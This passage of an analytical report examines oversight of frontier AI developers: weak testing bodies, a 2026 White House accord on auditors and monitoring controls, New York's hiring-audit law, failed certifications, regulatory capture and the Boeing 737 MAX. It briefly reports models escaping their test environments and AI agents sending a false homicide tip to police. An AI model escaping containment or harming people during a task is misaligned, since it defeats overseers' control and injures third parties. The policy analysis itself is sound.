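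CAISI, the American testing center, is weak because it has little money and no legal power over developers. Its staff also report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). More money would not settle whose interests that arrangement serves.

### Four ways to be weak

| What is missing | How to recognize it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The company can refuse, narrow or end an examination without breaking a rule | METR could return to OpenAI to study the Hugging Face attack only when OpenAI invited it |
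| Capacity | The budget decides how long an examination lasts, and legal powers go unused | CAISSI's budget would cover only a small staff |
| Information | The overseer learns about failures from victims, journalists or the company | California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but has no inspectors to discover the breach |
| Sanctions | The same criticism appears year after year | INPO criticized managers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant for years with little effect |

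An oversight body that is strong in three of these respects can still fail because of the fourth. For example, an inspector with skilled staff and the power to impose large fines achieves little if the company chooses which records the inspector sees.

These signs can also mislead. An overseer may impose few fines because it misses violations or because companies are obeying the rules. The best way to tell which is for someone else to repeat part of the overseer's work.

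### What six companies promised at the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the voluntary commitments of 2023.

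The accord is 308 words long and describes four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside "auditor or evaluator" that also checks them, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems. The controls should cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking into other systems. Infosecurity Magazine reported that three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

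The accord contained no dates. Officials from the president's AI task force met the companies on December 3, and the White House then published the deadlines in the table. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the statement.

| Promise | Deadline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | What the minimum is |
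| Internal monitoring team | Form it by December 31, 2026 | Its size, and whether managers can overrule it |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by December 31, 2026 | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, when it must finish, and whether anyone will publish the results |
| Board committee | The companies "will aim to" hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 | What the committee must do about a serious finding |
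| Regular meetings to set industry standards | None | What the standards will cover |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The board committees face the same deadline as the internal standards. A committee that met on January 31 could check whether the company had written its standards, but would have little evidence of how well they worked.

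The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer that intended its filter to stop half of all dangerous requests could pass with a filter that let the other half through.

### The accord's four weaknesses

No federal agency supervises compliance with the accord, which gives auditors no right to enter a company or demand its records. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors and no standard of independence. Each company can therefore negotiate its own terms. OpenAI says its agreements with its four evaluators support its commitments under the accord, but those agreements already differ from one another. OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo Research can speak to, and Transluce can use only the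 models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Auditors are scarce because all six companies need one at once, and only a few hundred people do this work full time. The December meeting left four weeks for hiring. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so money alone would not end the shortage.

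Everyone outside the companies has trouble getting information. The signatories did not promise to publish audit reports or send them to the government. *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the White House did not answer directly when the Associated Press asked how the administration would monitor the companies.

The accord also carries no penalties, though the companies have some reason to worry about displeasing the president. After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about a homicide to a Philadelphia police website, the White House said that notifying the government and fixing the problem were "not optional". The accord commits companies to fixing the problems they find but does not require them to notify the government, and a company in favor with the White House might have less to fear from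 failing to do either.

### A first step, or a pledge in the form of an audit

Supporters can point out that the Trump administration, which had resisted almost any check on AI companies, now accepts that outsiders should examine their controls. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, writes that administration officials had been suspicious of the leading evaluators, partly because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

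The four layers also resemble those in banks and listed companies, where managers run the controls, internal auditors test them, outside auditors test them again and directors oversee the process. The National Law Review argues that a general duty to have tested controls may stay relevant longer than a law that specifies how to build a model. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, the companies would already have the teams and committees in place.

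Even a voluntary promise can have some legal force. American consumer protection law forbids deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could take action against a company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit. After the September meeting, the FTC announced it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers. But an accurate statement that a company has hired an auditor would not be deceptive, however little the auditor did.

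Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that two developers could both keep the promise even if one commissioned a rigorous examination and the other a superficial one. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the observation follows from the promise's wording. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, told the Associated Press that the 2023 commitments at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports.

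The accord is still informal assurance. It has an examiner and a report, as an audit does, but it has no agreed criteria, gives no outsider the right to read the report, and sets no consequence for failure. The December deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because outsiders will be able to see whether each company has named an auditor.

The accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to do less than Sam Altman had pledged in September. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it cited the accord but not Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that OpenAI was backing away from the pledge, though he hoped he was wrong.

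### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has tried compulsory audits of algorithms on a small scale. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although the employer might be sued under other discrimination laws.

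For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools. The city's rules also cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet that test. An employer that expected a bad ratio had a reason to decide that its tool didn't meet the test, since a published report could help a rejected candidate sue. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

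The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of its work. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. Employers that ignore the law also fail to notify candidates about the software, and candidates who don't know about it can't easily complain. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 help line, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right place.

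Department staff checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The difference suggests that the department lacked expertise or effort, since much of the evidence was available to it.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of using an unaudited hiring tool counts as a separate violation. An employer that used one for a year could in theory owe more than $500,000. The fines had little effect because the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection rarely discovered a violation.

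Frontier AI audits would avoid some of these problems. There are only a handful of developers, and Illinois will list the large ones it expects to be audited, so a missing report will be easy to notice. Judging the quality of a published report will be much harder, and the city's staff did this badly even with simple disclosures.

### Certificates before two disasters

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Many could not get out because the windows had bars and exits were locked. A few weeks earlier RINA, an Italian certification company, had certified that the factory met SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. A local firm had inspected the factory for RINA.

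A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire as part of an extortion scheme. Workers would still have had a better chance of escaping if the exits had been open. RINA denied responsibility. The inspectors had no power to close the factory, and the workers, who had the most to lose from a careless inspection, had not hired them.

In the second case, the law required the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) to get a certificate from an authorized private body before selling breast implants in the European Union. PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants.

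TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. According to a 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French officials discovered the silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures.

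The court decided that certifiers such as TÜV had the authority to make surprise visits, inspect records and test products, but no general duty to do so unless they had evidence that something was wrong. TÜV could therefore follow the procedure and still miss the fraud, while a surgeon who saw the certification mark might assume that somebody had tested the gel.

People remember these two certificates because disasters followed, so the cases don't show how many other certificates were sound. They also don't show that a weak audit made things worse. Foreign brands might have bought clothes from Ali Enterprises without any certificate. The link between the certificate and the harm is closer in PIP's case, because the company could not legally have sold its implants in Europe without a certificate.

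### When a weak audit is worse than none

The false-comfort argument is that a weak audit does more harm than no audit, because it reduces the danger slightly but makes people much less cautious. In the earlier example of 1,000 safeguards, a clean report from an honest auditor that catches just 20% of defects lowers the chance of a defect only from 20% to 17.4%. If customers respond by using the product for 15% more dangerous work, the expected harm returns to its original level (0.174 × 1.15 = 0.20), and any larger increase pushes it higher. With the auditor that catches 70% of defects, customers would have to increase such use to about 2.7 times its original level to cancel the benefit.

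Customers can sensibly use a product more when it is safer, as long as they know how much safer it is. Those who can't check are the most likely to misjudge this. Scholl writes that before 2008, in the worst cases, banks knew how risky their highly rated bundles of loans were and took advantage of it. Others bore much of the cost, and the rating agencies faced no penalty for years.

According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote after signing the accord that its controls and audits "should give people more confidence" in AI. At the time, the signatories had not set a date for hiring auditors. From January, the companies will be able to say truthfully that they have outside auditors, even if none has completed an audit. There is no good evidence yet on whether such assurances will lead customers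 to take more risks.

A weak audit can also reduce the pressure for a law, because legislators have limited time and regulating an industry that already has auditors looks less urgent. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules, and David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that it was "no substitute for hard law". The accord has not stopped lawmakers so far. California enacted its two laws on auditors the following month, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and Illinois still plans to require audits from 2028. A harder test will come when Congress debates a federal requirement, because the companies can then point to auditors they have already hired.

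The third danger is that responsibility for harm shifts. When PIP went bankrupt, women seeking compensation sued TÜV, which replied that PIP had deceived it too. An AI developer might similarly argue in court that it had relied on its auditor, while the auditor blamed its limited access. The accord offers no legal protection, and under California's new law an audit is only one piece of evidence about whether a developer took care. This danger is small for now, but it would grow if legislators gave audited companies immunity without setting a minimum standard for the audit.

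### When a weak audit helps

Even a poor audit can leave records that someone better equipped can use. New York's law produced only 18 reports in the sample, but it gave researchers and the comptroller records to examine. After the PIP scandal, the European Union required certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. Legislators could write that rule because investigators could establish what PIP's certifier had and had not done.

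For AI, this benefit depends on publication, which the accord leaves to the companies. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more promising. Six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will include the questions they could not assess. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. A future auditor or legislator could learn from such a refusal which powers the next agreement needs.

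Auditors also improve with practice, which is the strongest argument for starting AI audits before the institutions are ready. As METR's access grew from informal tests in 2023 to six staff working inside Anthropic, it learned which data to request and which contract terms to insist on. Without such practice, the people carrying out the first compulsory audits would have no experience inside a frontier developer.

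The accord could also help later legislation, though it deserves little credit for the proposals already in Congress, since the FRONTIER Act came two months earlier. Its best contribution would be a set of audits whose failures Congress could study. The companies could make this possible by publishing each audit's scope, access and duration, which would reveal few secrets.

On balance, weak audits of AI developers are probably better than none for now, because legislators are still active, companies get little legal protection from an audit, and the field badly needs experienced auditors. The balance would change if Congress accepted the accord in place of a legal requirement, or if courts treated hiring an auditor as proof of care.

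## When the overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer's decisions shift from serving the public interest to serving the interests of those it oversees. In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought industries mainly wanted the government to hold back their competitors. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. Companies often win such fights because each has a lot of money at stake, while each customer loses too little to organize.

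### Why an overseer might keep quiet

A regulator can help a company by not reporting what it finds. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models this with a company that knows its own costs, an agency that sometimes discovers them, and a Congress that knows only what the agency reports. If the agency finds proof that the company's costs are low, it can report the proof or pretend it found nothing. The company earns more if the agency keeps quiet, so it has a reason to share the gain with the agency.

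The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose an inspector finds a flaw that will cost a developer $1 million if the government hears of it. The developer can offer the inspector favors, such as a future job. But it may have to spend $2 to give the inspector something worth $1, because favors carry legal risks and most people would rather have cash. The inspector will report the flaw if the reward for reporting is at least as large as the best favor the developer can afford:

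reward ≥ developer's stake ÷ cost of giving the inspector $1 of benefit

| Cost of giving the inspector $1 of benefit | Most the developer can offer for silence | Does the inspector report the flaw for a $400,000 reward? |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 | $800,000 | No |
| $2 | $500,000 | No |
| $4 | $250,000 | Yes |

In the middle row, a reward of $600,000 would be enough, because the developer would have to spend $1.2 million to save $1 million.

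The reward can include promotion and professional pride as well as money, but no government could offer enough to match the stakes in frontier AI. If a report would cost a developer $1 billion, the reward would have to be $250 million even in the bottom row. A government therefore has to make favors harder to give or reduce what the developer stands to lose. In the model, Congress reduces the company's potential loss by changing its payment so that less depends on the agency's report. An AI regulator that could order a two-week fix would give developers less reason to buy silence than one that could only ban a model, though milder penalties also deter less.

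Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency can hide evidence but cannot invent it. A real inspector paid a bonus for every flaw they reported might exaggerate, which is a good reason to reward accuracy instead, as the pollution trial in Gujarat did.

### Capture without a bribe

An overseer can also come to favor an industry without expecting anything in return. The law professor James Kwak (2014) argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. He describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency. When an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you," despite working for the agency that regulated the institution.

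Experiments support parts of this account. Trainee officers in the Swiss army, for example, trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. But Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that such influences decided a policy. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016), he adds that data on regulators' social ties are hard to find.

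Embedded AI evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, work in the conditions he describes. Their closeness to employees helps them learn what is going on, but over time they may start to see problems the way those employees do. One way to check for this would be to give the same evidence to an evaluator who has never worked at the company and compare the conclusions.

### What it takes to prove capture

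People often call a regulator captured just because its decision helped a company. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, want anyone who makes this claim to do three things:

- Describe the public interest in a way that others can challenge.
- Show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry meant to cause the change and did enough to plausibly account for a good part of it.

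In an 1892 letter, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that regulated the industry. Olney predicted that the regulator would come to see things from the railroads' point of view. Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as proof of regulatory capture, but it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected.

Carpenter and Moss also separate strong from weak capture. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regulator, and weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. A weakly captured regulator may have plenty of power, unlike the weak institutions described earlier. Carpenter and Moss think weak capture is fairly common and that reform is usually a better response than abolition.

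They admit that their standard will miss some real cases, because intent is hard to prove. Cultural capture would almost never meet it. It therefore makes sense to require full proof before accusing an official or abolishing an agency, but much less evidence before taking precautions.

### How Boeing's own employees helped certify the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA had certified the plane in March 2017. Its larger engines affected how it handled, so Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS.

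The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, since it can't hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. At Boeing, the FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported directly to the agency. Under a program that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its managers. When Boeing surveyed them in 2016, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

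Important information did not reach the FAA:

- A Boeing test pilot found that an unexpected activation of MCAS could be "catastrophic", but Boeing did not share the result, according to ASIS International. The pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond, while federal guidelines assume four.
- In 2016 a Boeing employee who was acting for the FAA raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them on, Business Jet Traveler reported.
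- Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training. As a result, American airlines' manuals and training materials did not mention MCAS.

No rule required Boeing to disclose the test pilot's result.

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records, with help from whistleblowers. They blamed Boeing's mistakes and secrecy for the crashes, and attributed the FAA's poor oversight to regulatory capture, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

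By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence of capture is mixed. A regulator that has been deceived lacks information, which makes it weak but not captured. The cases in which managers overruled their experts are better evidence, because the experts knew the facts and the managers still sided with the company. But those disputes concerned the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on another Boeing model, not MCAS. Capture may have had more influence on how much the FAA was willing to delegate. Congress shares responsibility for that, since it had pushed the FAA to delegate, most recently in a law passed three weeks before the first crash.

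In December 2020 Congress passed a law tightening this oversight. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees' work can face fines. The law also protects whistleblowers at manufacturers.

The employees still work for Boeing, though. An expert panel that Congress requested reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. The FAA had also taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, but it returned part of that job to Boeing in September 2025.

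The people who best understand a frontier model work for its developer, so an AI regulator would be tempted to delegate for the same reason the FAA was.

### Industry influence on AI policy

Frontier AI has all three features that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and concentrated resources.

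*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) is the most detailed study of such influence. It draws on 17 interviews, conducted in January and February 2024, with policy experts mostly from American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The table shows in how many interviews experts identified each of the most common kinds of influence.

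| Kind of influence | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Shaping which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influencing academics, for example through funding | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Benefiting from high social or technical status | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules than about rules that hold back competitors, the problem Stigler described, which came up in only three interviews. One expert thought such barriers were irrelevant when training a model already costs a billion dollars. The researchers had shown the experts a list of possible kinds of influence. The counts do not measure how much any of them changed a policy.

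**Political spending** has grown since then. In 2023, industry had already hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants stronger safeguards. This spending shows that companies are trying to influence policy, though not that they succeed, and in this case they funded groups with opposing aims.

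One case of **staff movement** comes close to meeting the standard of proof. Cédric O, a former senior French official who had criticized the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU AI Act. The intent and action are clear, but the effect is less clear because the final Act regulates general-purpose models.

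Dependence on developers is harder to judge. METR had to rely on an OpenAI model to read most of the transcripts in its investigation of OpenAI's agents. Companies can also pay for technical staff in government. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme regulation. Industry-funded experts may be protecting the industry, or they may be spotting unworkable rules.

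**Companies have also helped write the standards.** Anthropic's safety policy and the White House commitments of 2023 came before any American law on frontier AI, and one expert said such announcements set the agenda for regulation. California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish safety policies of this kind, but the developers still write them. Legislators may have copied the idea because it suited the industry or because nobody had a better-tested one. It would be a stronger sign of capture if a legislature went against the advice of independent experts and dropped a specific minimum safeguard after developers objected.

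Groups other than developers could also capture an AI regulator. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that doctors, lawyers, teachers and other professionals whose income AI threatens would put pressure on a central agency.

### When experts join the companies they wrote about

In November 2026 Ziosi and 12 other writers published their report on how California should carry out its frontier AI law. The author notes disclose that one writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had since moved to Anthropic, and that Ball, a member of the advisory group, had moved to OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, had joined the California agency that receives developers' incident reports.

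These moves could mean that companies reward helpful experts, or just that few people understand the subject and everyone wants to hire them. The table lists facts that would help distinguish between these explanations.

| Fact to check | Would suggest capture | Would suggest scarce expertise |
|---|---|---|
| When job talks began | While the expert was still working on the policy | After the work was finished |
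| The expert's views | They moved toward the company's during the talks | They had been the same for years |
| Effect on the company | The advice removes duties the expert once supported | The advice adds duties or costs |
| Other experts | Those without ties to the company disagree | They reach the same conclusion independently |

The report recommends that California improve its system for evaluating AI and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Both changes would bring more scrutiny to Anthropic, so the advice itself is not evidence that Cuéllar was favoring a future employer. The notes do not record when anyone's job talks began.

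Ball's case is harder to judge because some developers may prefer his proposed private verifiers to a central regulator. But he had argued for them publicly before joining OpenAI. Hiring someone who already agrees with the company is not improper, though it still removes an independent voice from the public debate, and younger experts may notice which opinions lead to well-paid jobs.

Neither man could impose his recommendations on anyone. To show that a company captured policy through an outside expert, a critic would also have to show that officials followed the expert's advice. An inspector who negotiated for a job with a company while examining it would be a much clearer case of capture.

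### Ways to resist capture, and what they cost

**A formal role for public-interest groups.** *Responsive Regulation* (Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, 1992) proposed letting a public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with companies, and take a company to court if the regulator won't. A company would then have to buy the silence of both the regulator and the group. In the earlier example, a developer that spent $800,000 on favors for the inspector could spend only $200,000 on the group before silence cost more than it saved.

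The group would need expensive experts, and it might have to see dangerous biological information or trade secrets. A developer or its investors could also win it over with donations. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is to let other groups compete for the role. But adding a group can backfire. In one version of Laffont and Tirole's model, the company produces less when Congress doesn't know its costs, and environmentalists want it to produce less. Both therefore gain if the agency hides certain facts. This result depends heavily on assuming that Congress can't shut the company down. In AI, a group that wanted to stop all frontier development might prefer not to publicize evidence that a safeguard works.

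**Protection for whistleblowers** costs less because it needs few additional experts, and it can let people bypass a captured manager. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It does not list outside evaluators, so it would not clearly protect someone in the position of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, who disputed the company's account of their contacts with outsiders. Broader protection would increase the risk of leaks and mistaken accusations. Companies can also weaken a reporting system by running it themselves and identifying who complained.

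**Overlapping overseers** make it harder for a company to control every decision. After the second MAX crash, China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did. Overlap costs money and takes up scarce specialists' time, and each overseer may assume that another has checked a problem. Overlap can also make capture easier if companies can choose among overseers. Before 2008, according to Kwak, one American banking regulator appeared to attract fee-paying institutions by promising lax rules. AI developers should therefore have to answer to all of their overseers rather than choose one.

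**Publishing reasons** would help most when managers overrule their technical staff, as they did at the FAA. An AI regulator could publish both the experts' recommendation and the managers' reason for rejecting it, with dangerous details removed. It could also list its meetings with developers. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab, calls for binding rules on contact between governments and industry, drawing on experience with tobacco, drug and oil companies. Staff may write less candidly if they expect publication, and companies can overwhelm a regulator with technical comments. Openness also doesn't guarantee that a regulator will change course. When an American banking regulator proposed overriding state laws in 2003, it received more than 2,700 comments, and most of those that weren't form letters opposed the plan. The regulator made some changes but kept the central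 rule.

**Limits on changing jobs** take away one of the easiest favors a company can offer its overseer. American law makes aircraft manufacturers wait two years before a former FAA official who oversaw them can represent them before the agency. The official can still advise the company behind the scenes. A wider ban would close that gap but discourage people from becoming regulators, because it would deprive them of attractive careers afterward. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) studies this trade-off.

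Paying people during the waiting period would reduce the deterrent. If 20 specialists left a government testing center each year and it paid each of them $300,000 to stay away from developers for 12 months, it would spend $6 million a year, or 60% of CAISSI's current budget. A cheaper rule would cover only developers a person had recently examined. It would also require officials to disclose job talks with a company immediately and step aside from any decision about it. The industry could still lobby for exceptions, and legislators may drop such a rule altogether, as California's did for auditors.
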